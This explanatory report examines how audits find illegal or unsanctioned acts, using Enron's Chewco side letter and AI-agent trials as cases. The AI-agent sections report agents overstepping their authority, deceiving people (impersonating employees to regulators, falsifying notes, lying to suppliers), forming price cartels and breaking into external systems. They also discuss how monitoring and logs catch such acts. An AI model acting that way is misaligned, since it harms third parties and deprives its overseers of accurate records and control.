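### Judging an item is easier than finding it

An auditor can use these rules to judge an item only after someone has found it. SAB 99 gives the SEC staff's guidance on evaluating misstatements that the company or its auditor has already identified. AS 2105, as described earlier, recognizes that it is ordinarily impractical for auditors to plan tests to find misstatements that matter only because of their nature.

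Auditors need something to search for. An auditor can easily list all payments above $250,000 because every entry has an amount, but no field records whether a payment was a bribe. A bribe disguised as a consulting fee may have the same kind of invoice, approval and bank record as a genuine fee. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to find out what each consultant did and who else received money. That is possible for a few consultants in a country where bribery is common, but it would be much harder for 400,000 payments if the auditor did not know what kind of harm to look for.

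Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act requires an audit to include procedures that give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts with a direct and material effect on the accounts. A breach of tax law is a typical example, because it changes the amount of tax the company should record. Many bribes, like most breaches of environmental or workplace safety law, affect the accounts only indirectly, when someone discovers them and the company has to pay a fine or disclose a possible claim.

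Auditors have a much weaker duty to look for illegal acts with indirect effects. The version of the PCAOB's *Illegal Acts by Clients* that applied until the end of 2016 states that an audit "provides no assurance that illegal acts will be detected". The standard is now AS 2405, and the PCAOB (2023) confirmed that an audit still does not normally include procedures designed to detect illegal acts with indirect effects.

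The older text gives two reasons for this limited duty. The further an illegal act is from the events that accounts normally record, the less likely auditors are to notice it. Auditors are also not normally qualified to decide whether an act is illegal, which may require a lawyer or a court. Even when a violation could have material consequences, an auditor may not learn of it unless the company mentions it or the records contain signs of a government investigation.

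Auditors have to ask managers and the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts, whether they know of any violations. They also get written statements from managers. They need to do more only if they come across specific information, such as an unauthorised transaction, an unexplained payment to an official or a large fee for unspecified services. They then question managers above the people involved, if possible. In an AI-run company, the manager above might be another agent that relies on the same records.

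AS 2810 has a longer list of warning signs that should make an auditor reconsider the risk of fraud. Several could apply to a company that uses AI agents, including access to systems beyond what a job requires, missing electronic evidence and no evidence that anyone tested changes to a program. In the earlier example, an auditor who noticed that the contract gave an outsider access would have good reason to investigate. But for this purpose, the PCAOB defines fraud as an intentional act that results in a material misstatement of the accounts. The contract might not cause any misstatement, so the auditor could investigate and correctly conclude that there was no fraud of this kind.

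The size of a possible illegal act matters much less if the auditor learns of it. Section 10A requires the auditor to determine whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and to consider its effect on the accounts. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must also inform the right managers and make sure the audit committee knows. These duties apply even if nobody thinks the effect is material, so the board could hear about a single small bribe.

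Getting the information out of the company is much harder. Under Section 10A, the auditor must report to the full board if the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not dealt with it properly, and this failure would probably lead the auditor to resign or change the audit report. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC a copy of the board report within another business day. Outside such cases, auditors do not ordinarily have to tell third parties, and the older text says confidentiality usually prevents them from doing so. Someone who could be harmed by what an AI agent bought might therefore hear nothing, even if the auditor found the purchase and understood the danger.

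### A proposal to make auditors look harder

In June 2023, the PCAOB proposed to replace AS 2405 and remove the distinction between direct and indirect effects. Auditors would have had to identify the laws and regulations whose violation could materially affect a company's accounts, assess the risk of such violations and look for signs of them. The proposal also stated that violations by anyone acting on the company's behalf would count, including people who are not managers or employees. If the PCAOB revives that wording, it may have to decide whether it covers AI agents.

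The PCAOB argued that the old distinction had confused investors and limited what auditors did. Violations of environmental or money-laundering laws can lead to very large penalties, even though auditors treat their effects on the accounts as indirect. The board also expected that detecting violations earlier would let companies correct them sooner. Some audit firms already did more than the standard required, for example by reading companies' correspondence with regulators or reviewing whistleblower complaints. But the firms generally had no specific procedures for finding violations with indirect effects.

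The board's inspections also show that auditors may select an item and still not recognise that it is illegal. The failures to apply AS 2405 that inspectors found generally involved loans from companies to their own officers, which US law prohibits. The companies had disclosed the loans in their accounts or in the information published with them, but the auditors did not realise the loans were illegal. Requiring auditors to search more widely would not have solved this problem unless they also knew more law.

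Critics objected mainly to the scope of the proposal. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's client briefing *Another Step in Seeking to Broaden the Scope of Public Company Audits* (2023), the only two accountants on the board voted against the proposal, partly because they thought it would expand audits too much. The auditor of a large multinational would have to consider safety, privacy, trade and environmental laws in many countries, and would often need to hire lawyers. The company would pay for this extra work even if it had broken no laws.

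Others doubted that auditors could do the work well. Lawyers writing on JD Supra, a legal news site, said the proposal would probably draw auditors into complicated questions of legal compliance. The objection is reasonable, since existing standards already say that auditors are not normally competent to decide what is illegal. It is weaker against asking auditors to notice signs of trouble and call in a specialist, which the proposal allowed. For high-stakes actions by AI agents, though, even noticing the signs may require a chemist or a computer security expert.

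The PCAOB held a public discussion of the proposal in March 2024 and reopened it for comments. That November, a spokesperson said the board would take no further action on it that year, as Ho (2024) reported in *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*. The board set the project aside after Donald Trump won the presidential election. In May 2026, its new leaders dropped almost all the rule-writing projects they had inherited, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026).

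Within weeks, in June 2026, the board asked the public whether it should revisit old projects, including this one, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Seeks Public Input on Standard Setting Priorities for the First Time* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had again called on the board to withdraw the 2023 proposal. But the Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's own association, recommended making illegal acts and fraud a priority in its *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026).

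By November 2026, the PCAOB was again considering changes to AS 2405, its standard on illegal acts. Its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page describes a project to modernise the standard with a "scalable, risk-based approach" and to consider bringing it closer to Section 10A and international standards. The staff were still working out a plan and had not published a new proposal, so AS 2405 remained in force. They separately planned to write guidance on how companies' use of advanced AI in financial reporting affects audits.

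### Harm to investors and harm to everyone else

Even if the PCAOB had adopted the 2023 proposal, auditors would have looked only for violations that could have a material effect on the accounts. To show how much violations can harm investors, the board cited the case of a Brazilian mining company that agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle SEC charges over misleading disclosures before a deadly dam collapse. The people who lived near the dam had far more at stake than investors did, but an auditor following the proposal would have considered the dam's safety only because a collapse could cost the company money.

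This difference often matters less with bribery. Bribery is illegal and governments prosecute it, so a company that pays bribes risks fines and lost contracts. That gives investors a financial reason to care about the same payments that harm the public. There may be no such link for a high-stakes action by an AI agent. Renting a server is legal, and its use may never be traced back to the company. SAB 99 does not address whether investors might consider an event important for non-financial reasons.

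An action that could cause a catastrophe is material to investors if it is likely enough to lead to claims that bankrupt the company. Under AS 2810, a payment whose importance depends on a possible liability is material only if the chance of that liability is more than remote. Investors also can't normally lose more than they have invested, however much harm the company does to others.

Suppose the example company is worth $200 million and its agent's $4,800 payment has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm to everyone is $10 million. But the investors' expected loss is 0.1% of $200 million, or $200,000, even if the harm would certainly be traced to the company and wipe it out. That is a fifth of the company's materiality level, so an auditor who found the payment and understood the danger could reasonably judge it immaterial.

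## Enron's side agreement with Chewco

On 30 December 1997, Enron, a large US energy company, signed a letter under which it put about $6.6 million into two bank accounts. When its accountants reviewed the letter nearly four years later, they concluded that Enron had overstated its profits for 1997 to 2000 by about $400 million and had left even larger debts out of its financial statements. The fullest description of the letter is in *Report of Investigation* (2002), by Powers, Troubh and Winokur, the committee of Enron's board that investigated the affair.

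### A partner that kept debt off the accounts

Since 1993, Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, had owned an investment partnership called JEDI. Enron had put in $250 million of its own shares and CalPERS $250 million in cash. Because they controlled JEDI jointly, Enron could report its share of JEDI's profits without showing JEDI's debts as its own. In 1997, Enron wanted CalPERS to invest in a larger partnership and agreed to pay $383 million for CalPERS's stake in JEDI. Enron then needed a new partner to keep JEDI's debts off its balance sheet.

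Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, first proposed to run the new partner, Chewco Investments, himself. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose this to shareholders, so Michael Kopper, an employee who reported to Fastow, ran it instead. Kopper was junior enough that the disclosure rule did not apply. Enron's lawyers drew up the documents in about 48 hours, and Chewco bought the CalPERS stake with bank loans that Enron guaranteed.

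### The 3% rule

Chewco was a special purpose entity, the accounting term for an entity that exists for a narrow purpose. Under the rules of the time, a company could leave such an entity out of its own accounts if an independent owner controlled it and had put in equity worth at least 3% of its total capital. That equity had to stay at risk for the whole deal, meaning the owner could lose it if the investment did badly. Robert Herdman, the SEC's chief accountant, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on Enron in December 2001 that the outside money was there to give the entity enough substance to count as independent.

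By the end of 1997, Chewco's capital was:

$240 million (loan from Barclays, a British bank) + $132 million (advance from JEDI) + $11.5 million (equity) = $383.5 million

The equity was almost exactly 3% of the total, but none of it came from an ordinary outside investor. Enron and Kopper had tried and failed to find one. Kopper put in about $125,000, and Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million through two intermediary companies, Big River and Little River. The documents called the interest "yield" so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. According to Powers and colleagues, this was not unusual at the time.

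### What the letter changed

Barclays wanted collateral for the $11.4 million it had put in. In the letter of 30 December, Enron agreed that Chewco could use $6,580,000 of a $16.6 million payment from JEDI to fill two reserve accounts. These accounts served as the collateral, with $6,382,600 for Big River and $197,400 for Little River. JEDI wired the money to Barclays the same day.

The part of Barclays' money that this cash secured was not at risk, so it did not count towards the 3%. That left at most $4.9 million of Chewco's equity at risk, or about 1.3% of its capital. Enron should therefore have included Chewco in its accounts from the start, and JEDI too, because JEDI could stay out only if Chewco did.

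Chewco might have failed the test even without the letter. Kopper worked for Enron, so his $125,000 arguably did not count as outside money, and the Barclays money alone was 2.97% of the capital. It is also doubtful that anyone independent of Enron controlled Chewco. But only the collateral problem was indisputable, and it was the reason Enron corrected its accounts.

### A small amount with a large effect

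In October 2001, after press reports about Chewco, Enron's board asked for a briefing. Staff went back through the documents, found the ones about the reserve accounts and showed them to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. On 8 November, Enron announced that it would restate its accounts. The committee gives these figures for Chewco and JEDI:

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction in net income | Increase in debt |
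|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million (27%) | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million (19%) | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $153 million (17%) | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $91 million (9%) | $628 million |

The reductions in net income add up to $405 million, about 62 times the $6.58 million in the letter. The debt figures are year-end balances, so adding them would count the same debt more than once. The 1997 debt figure alone is 108 times the amount in the letter. Enron's *Form 8-K* (2001), which announced the restatement, has slightly different, unaudited income reductions for 1997 and 1998. These lower the total to $396 million and the ratio to 60.

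These ratios reflect profits that Enron was not entitled to report because of the letter, not a $405 million loss that the letter caused. The effect was so large because the 3% rule was all or nothing. If an outsider had put another $6.6 million at risk, Enron might have been able to properly leave out all of the debt. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told the House hearing that a company could use the rule to move a deal off its balance sheet and still keep 97% of the risks and rewards. He said that Andersen had argued unsuccessfully for a stricter approach.

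The $6.58 million was unlikely to attract attention for its size, since it was only 0.03% of Enron's total assets in 1997. Enron's auditors had proposed corrections to 1997 income totaling a net $51 million, about eight times as much, but Enron did not make them until the restatement because they had seemed immaterial. Those corrections equaled almost half of the year's reported net income, although a large one-off charge had made that income unusually low. The later guidance in SAB 99 would have helped only an auditor who already had the letter.

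### What Andersen said it had seen

Andersen reviewed Chewco in 1997 and billed Enron $80,000 for the work. Berardino testified that his auditors knew $11.4 million had come from a large international bank and concluded that it met the 3% test. According to Hart Energy, he explained that Andersen had only recently learned of a separate agreement on cash collateral. He told the House hearing that "important information was not revealed to our team". By then, Andersen had notified Enron's audit committee of possible illegal acts.

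Powers and colleagues could neither confirm nor disprove this. The working papers Andersen let them read showed that the auditors knew about the $16.6 million payment from JEDI and had traced the cash to JEDI's records. Powers and colleagues did not know how far the auditors had traced the money, or whether they should have found the reserve accounts. If the auditors had traced it to the recipients, they would probably have seen $6.6 million going to the bank that was supposed to be providing equity.

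People at Enron also disagreed about whether the arrangement was a secret. The officer who signed the letter told the committee he didn't remember the reserve accounts. Others said everyone involved had discussed the accounts openly, and substantial evidence from the time supports this. That doesn't settle what Andersen knew, since those involved could have discussed the accounts among themselves without disclosing them to the auditor. Some evidence suggests Enron later tried to avoid Andersen's attention. Its 2001 contract to buy out Chewco described a $5.7 million item only as "breakage costs", possibly to avoid making the auditors curious.

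Neither side was neutral. Winokur had been an Enron director throughout, although he took no part in the committee's conclusions about the board. Andersen dismissed the committee's work as "nothing more than a self-review" in Accountancy Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002). The committee complained that Andersen had not let it interview the auditors. CNN/Money (2002) reported that Berardino denied his firm had refused to cooperate and said Enron had stopped trying to include it. The Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron* quotes the committee's conclusion that Andersen had failed in its professional responsibilities, but that conclusion is about Andersen's audits of Enron in general and does not show that the auditors saw the letter.

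### Why a sample could not have found it

Berardino told the hearing that auditors use samples "to inspect the transactions as the company presents us the information". Sampling works only if the company's records are complete. Enron's debt records omitted JEDI's and Chewco's borrowing, so an auditor could have checked every debt in Enron's ledger without finding any of it.

Under paragraph 17 of the PCAOB's AS 2315, an auditor who wants to find omitted items has to sample from a source that includes them, not from the recorded items. For example, an auditor can look for unrecorded purchases by sampling payments made after year-end and checking whether any were for goods the company received before year-end. To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor can start from shipping documents and check that each shipment has a matching recorded sale.

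The letter was harder to find than an ordinary unrecorded debt. JEDI's records did show the $16.6 million payment, and an auditor who selected it would have seen a partnership paying one of its partners after selling an investment. To learn where the money had to go next and why, the auditor needed the agreement itself, because a ledger doesn't record such terms.

### Procedures that start outside the ledger

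Auditors have several ways to look for agreements that a company has not shown them, but most of these methods would have found only part of the Chewco side agreement.

Andersen's most promising check would have been to write to Barclays. Auditors confirm a deal by asking the other party about it and getting the reply directly, not through the company. If Andersen had asked only whether Barclays had supplied $11.4 million, Barclays could truthfully have said yes, which would have supported the wrong conclusion. Andersen would have had to ask whether anyone had guaranteed or secured the money and whether there were any other agreements. Barclays had insisted on the reserve accounts and would probably have mentioned them. But it had also accepted documents worded so that Enron could call the money equity, so it might have answered guardedly.

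Auditors searching later payments would probably have missed the reserve accounts, because JEDI funded them on 30 December and such searches usually start after the end of the year. The payment also came from JEDI, not Enron. An auditor with access to Chewco's books could still have learned a lot from the regular interest payments Chewco made on the supposed equity in the following months. In December 1998, Enron itself paid Chewco a $400,000 fee that nobody could later justify to the committee. An auditor who asked about that fee might have wondered who was behind Chewco.

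The board's minutes would not have revealed the letter either. A committee of the board discussed Chewco on 5 November 1997, almost eight weeks before Enron signed the letter. The minutes record that Fastow described Chewco as unaffiliated with Enron and showed a diagram with $11 million of equity, but neither the minutes nor the diagram gives a source for that money. An auditor who noticed the omission could have asked who the investor was.

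Auditors also test for related parties, meaning people or businesses close enough to a company to get special treatment. An auditor who compared the names on Chewco's documents with Enron's staff list would have found Kopper. The same check would have missed William Dodson, who received Kopper's interest in Big River and Little River that December. By 2002, it was common knowledge among Enron's finance staff that the two were domestic partners. Finding Kopper would not have proved that the equity was secured, but it would have given Andersen a strong reason to demand every agreement between Enron and Chewco, including this letter, which Kopper had signed.

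When auditors check revenue, they look for side letters, which are separate agreements that change the terms of a sale. A customer might sign a contract to buy $1 million of equipment while a side letter lets it return everything in January. Auditors ask customers whether such letters exist, question sales staff and check for large returns after the end of the year. Chewco was not a normal customer, but Enron did record $10 million of income in December 1997 from a fee that Chewco paid for Enron's guarantee. If Andersen had tested that fee by asking Chewco about side agreements, Kopper would probably have written the reply. The test depends on a reliable answer, and Barclays was a better source for one than Chewco.

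Andersen's best chance would have been to combine these procedures, for instance by identifying Kopper and then writing to Barclays. This would have been practical because Andersen already knew that hundreds of millions of dollars of debt depended on the 3% test. An auditor has the resources to check every fact behind a test like that, but doing the same for every agreement a company makes is much harder.

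### How an AI agent's contract would differ

Enron's letter caused accounting errors large enough to matter to investors, so the ordinary materiality standard eventually required a correction. Enron announced the restatement within about two weeks of staff finding the documents. The example company's contract, which gives an outsider access to its systems, might not require any correction to the accounts, even if the auditor read all of it. Enron's correction also took nearly four years, which would be far too late for an irreversible harm.

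The Chewco deal was made by people, whom the law can punish. Berardino pointed out that withholding information from an auditor was already illegal, and he agreed with the hearing's chairman that tougher consequences would help. Such penalties might deter a finance officer, but they would affect an AI agent only indirectly, by giving the people who run it a reason to keep better records and limit what it can sign.

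A side agreement could be easier to trace if an agent made it. Kopper refused to discuss the Chewco deal with the committee, and several others said they could not remember the reserve accounts. An agent that negotiates a contract may leave a log of every message it sent and received, which an auditor could search for promises of money or access. The log would be much better evidence than anyone's memory, provided it covers every channel the agent uses and the agent cannot edit it. Otherwise, the auditor would still be sampling from an incomplete record.

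An agent might also commit the company in a way that nobody thinks of as signing a contract. It could accept a supplier's terms by opening an account, or promise an outsider access in a chat message. A court might later rule that the promise was not binding, but the outsider could use the access as soon as the agent granted it.

A law firm drafted Enron's letter, an Enron officer and Kopper signed it, and someone had to authorise the transfer to Barclays, so staff could find the papers once they looked. If an AI agent agrees to terms by ticking a box on a website, the only evidence may be in its own log and the supplier's records. The auditor could write to the supplier to confirm the terms, but would first have to know that the supplier exists.

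## Trial businesses run by AI agents

In early 2025, the AI developer Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) and reports on several later trials describe what AI agents did when put in charge of real businesses. The sums were tiny, but some of the decisions were serious for legal or organisational reasons, and most of those would have left little or no trace in the accounts.

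### What the agents ran

In the first phase of Project Vend, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with its customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the agent's instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Some of its powers were simulated. Its emails reached only Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, which restocked the fridge and secretly posed as the wholesaler.

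This phase lasted a month, according to Particle News' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI's Operational Failures*. The shop lost money, and Anthropic says the steepest fall came when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and then sold them at a loss.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The business expanded to New York and London, and the agent could now see what each item had cost. A second agent acted as chief executive and a third designed merchandise. The shopkeeping agent still could not pay for anything itself, so a human completed every purchase. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. Anthropic published the results as charts, without a figure for total profit.

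Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. An auditor reading the accounts would at least have noticed those purchases.

In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent much more power when it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by Luna, an agent that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. The agent chose the stock, paid contractors and hired two shop assistants. By September, $60,000 was left, according to a reporter's account quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

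The company also opened a café in Stockholm that April, run by an agent nicknamed Mona that uses Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs.

Accounts differ on how freely these agents act. The reporter who visited Andon Market wrote that humans have to approve any decision the agent makes. But in *On Running a Real Business*, a post under its own name, the agent Luna claims to have approved stock orders, deals with artists and staff rota changes without prior human approval. An agent's description of its own authority is weak evidence. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a bzh.life article relaying a Bloomberg report, says that Andon Labs' staff handle personnel matters and legally employ the workers,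 so both accounts may be partly right.

### Onions, wages and a false chief executive

Three decisions from the second phase of Project Vend show how little the price of a commitment can reveal about its seriousness.

In the first, an Anthropic engineer asked the shop to fix a price in advance for a large amount of onions to be bought in January. The chief executive agent proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The customer would buy the onions directly from a supplier in January, and if the price had changed, either the shop or the customer would pay the other the difference. If onions had risen to $0.80 a pound, the top of the range the agent had found, the shop would have owed the customer 400 × $0.15 = $60.

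Neither agent saw a problem with the contract. Another employee then told them that it would break the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, and the chief executive agent cancelled the plan. The Act is aimed at trading on organised exchanges, so a court might not have applied it to a private deal like this one. But the agents hadn't considered whether the contract was legal, and they would presumably have been just as ready to sign one that was clearly illegal.

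The accounts would have shown almost no trace of the contract. No money changes hands when the two sides sign, and a contract priced near the market is then worth roughly nothing to either side. In January, an auditor might have found a payment of $60 or less with a plausible description. To see the legal problem, the auditor would have needed the messages in which the agents agreed on the terms, and some knowledge of commodities law.

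The second decision began when an employee claimed to have seen people taking items without paying. The agent offered that employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that the agent had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was below California's minimum wage, which was $16.50 in 2025. The agent backed down and said the chief executive would have had to approve the offer anyway.

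An offer of work does not appear in accounts. If the employee had accepted and worked ten hours, the books could have correctly recorded a $100 payment while omitting at least $65 in wages that the shop would still have owed. An auditor could have found the underpayment by comparing the pay with the hours worked, but only if someone had recorded the hours.

The third decision involved no money. Anthropic's staff were voting on a name for the chief executive agent, and one of them claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", suggested by a colleague called Mihir. The agent accepted this without evidence. When the same person proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", the agent announced that Mihir had been elected as actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to step in and give the job back to the agent they had chosen.

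This was arguably the most serious of the three mistakes, because the chief executive agent later told the shopkeeper that all financial decisions needed its approval. If a false chief executive had kept the job, he could have approved any payment the shop made. An auditor checking approvals would have found the required approval on every payment, and would have needed evidence from outside the shop, such as a decision by its owners, to learn that the wrong person held the job.

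A second agent, acting as chief executive, was also a poor safeguard. It turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared many of the same blind spots because they ran on the same model. An auditor who treated the second agent's approval as an independent check would have underestimated the risk.

### Promises and false records

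Other problems would have been hard to find because the records were wrong or incomplete. For a time in the first phase, the agent told customers to pay into an account it had made up on Venmo, a payment service. A ledger of money received would not include payments sent elsewhere. An auditor could have found a gap by comparing the goods that left the fridge with the shop's takings, but shoplifting or a free gift could have caused the same gap.

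The agent also claimed to have signed its first contract with Andon Labs in person, at the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*. A day later, its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. An auditor who relied on those notes instead of a log the agent could not edit would have had written evidence that the meeting happened.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the agent at the Stockholm café impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' description of a permit application to the police that included an invented sketch. Neither action needs to cost more than an application fee, which the café could record correctly. The harm would come if officials relied on the false information and the employees had to answer for statements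 they never made.

The café's accounts would have shown only part of some of its deals. A customer paid $952 for 300 codes for free coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. A bank statement would show both payments, but not that the café still owed 300 coffees, for which the customer had paid about $3.17 each. One barista told the AFP news agency that the agent regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. If the café was meant to repay him, its own payment records would not show that debt until he claimed the money.

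The accounts can also miss a failure to act. In August 2026, the agent at Andon Market recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs had to tell the agent to search its memory for the policy, and humans then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The payroll could have been correct throughout, even though nobody was enforcing the shop's attendance policy.

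Where these reports identify who noticed a problem, it was usually someone who had seen the agent's messages, and never someone who found it by reading the accounts. Andon Labs' founders say they monitor every interaction, which is practical for two small shops but would be very expensive for a company making 400,000 payments a year.

### Cartels in a simulated year

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the current version, each agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and deals with late deliveries and demands for refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs.

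Claude Opus 5 led the table in July 2026 with an average of $11,181.87, according to TechFeed. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, more than five times as much.

In a separate contest called Vending-Bench Arena, agents run competing machines and can email, trade with and pay one another. In the round on 24 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Claude Opus 5's $11,182 result comes from the test in which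 it ran a business alone, although both articles attribute it to this contest.

If real competitors agreed on prices in this way, they could face prosecution. Yet their accounts might only look better, because the extra revenue would be real and they could record it correctly. A Vending-Bench score has the same weakness, because it measures how much money an agent ends up with, not how the agent got it. Someone had to read the messages to find the broken agreements.

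Agents may behave worse in the simulation than they would in a real company. They are told to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, wording that few owners would use. An agent may also treat a simulated competitor as an opponent in a game. The results are therefore better evidence that these models can make and break secret agreements than of how often they would do so at work.

### Whether newer models made fewer errors

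Newer models are probably better at the ordinary work of running a shop. Project Vend's results improved between its two phases, but Anthropic changed the tools, instructions and procedures as well as the model. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic's employees had also grown tired of pressing the agent for discounts. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about the newer model by itself. The onion contract, the wage offer and the false chief executive all occurred in the more successful second phase.

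Agents have shown some signs of progress since then. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that the machine at Anthropic later ran so well that it became boring, and that a newer agent had rejected a forged letter of authorisation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Petersson sells this kind of testing and has an interest in its success, but rejecting the letter is an improvement on the earlier agent, which believed a lie about the vote.

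Pay has improved too. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) reports that Andon Market's workers earn $22 to $24 an hour and that mistakes in the rota closed the shop for several days. The higher pay may not show that the agent understands employment law. Andon Labs is the legal employer, and Petersson said the company would have stepped in if the agent had set a poor salary at the café.

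In the simulations, honesty did not improve steadily from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 mostly avoided the deception that the company had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It still joined price cartels, though less often, and it earned less money. Deceptive negotiation returned with Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another of the company's simulations. Claude Opus 5 then broke its 11 agreements in July.

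More capable agents may therefore make fewer careless mistakes without breaking fewer rules. That would make an auditor's job harder, because an auditor can ask about a loss on metal cubes but has much less reason to investigate an agent that profits from a secret agreement.

These trials cannot show how often an agent would make a serious unsanctioned commitment in an ordinary business. The reports describe striking incidents but do not count all the decisions the agents made. In Project Vend, many of the customers were trying to trick the agent, so it probably made more errors than it would have with normal customers. But staff were watching and could stop a bad decision within hours, so the errors did less damage than they might have elsewhere. None of the errors was catastrophic, but a shop that sells snacks or candles gives an agent few chances to cause a catastrophe.

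The businesses were also too small to test whether an auditor's materiality threshold would hide such decisions. At one point in the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's shop had revenue of $2,649, so a $260 contract was almost a tenth of its revenue. At the example company described earlier, the same contract would be 0.026% of materiality.

Larger trials with less supervision may follow. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents with access to email, phones and banking. Owners may not read every message their agents send.

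## Unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 2026

In the small trial businesses, people could read almost every message the agents sent. In mid-2026, AI agents took much more serious unsanctioned actions where nobody was reading their messages as they worked. They broke into the systems of an AI company, a government health portal and several other organisations, mostly during tests by AI developers or a government institute. The organisations have since published when the agents acted and when someone noticed, so the cases provide evidence of what kind of check finds such actions.

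The largest case was a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August. On the same day, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave METR's investigators access to the agents' records.

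Anthropic then searched its own tests and found three more break-ins, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains in its *Incident Report* that agents targeted real people and organisations during one of its tests. The fourth case concerns a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents the Australian government released in November.

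| Case | What the agents did | Agents or runs | Payment reported | Possible harm | Who discovered it | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Broke into its systems and copied private data and code | About 700 agents | None | Theft of users' data; tampering with software that others rely on | Hugging Face's monitoring; OpenAI later traced the attack to its own agents | About 2 days; 9 days for OpenAI |
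| Three organisations (Anthropic's tests) | Broke into their systems, in one case after publishing malicious software | 6 of 141,006 runs | None | Theft of data and passwords; spread of malicious software | Anthropic, by searching old test records | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| UK tests | Tried to plant malicious code in public software, using false identities | 10 of 122 runs | None | Malicious code reaching everyone who uses the software | AISI's security monitoring | Up to 3 days |
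| Medicare portal | Entered a government portal and read non-public files | 1 agent | None | Exposure or alteration of government data | OpenAI, by searching old test records | Up to 54 days |

None of the organisations reported that an agent had paid for anything. The closest case was in one of Anthropic's tests, where an agent tried several ways to get money for a phone number so that it could open an account. It failed, then found a free alternative and published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems. An auditor would have had no payment to find, and only a very small one if the agent had managed to pay.

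In October, news reports described AI agents acting in US bank accounts. Those cases would be closer to the example company's $4,800 payment because money is directly at stake. However, the reports rely largely on unnamed sources, so they are not yet reliable evidence of how many agents took part, how much money was at risk or who noticed.

### How people found out

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. Its monitoring software, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine alerts, flagged the break-in within about two days. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it knew that AI agents had attacked it but not who was running them.

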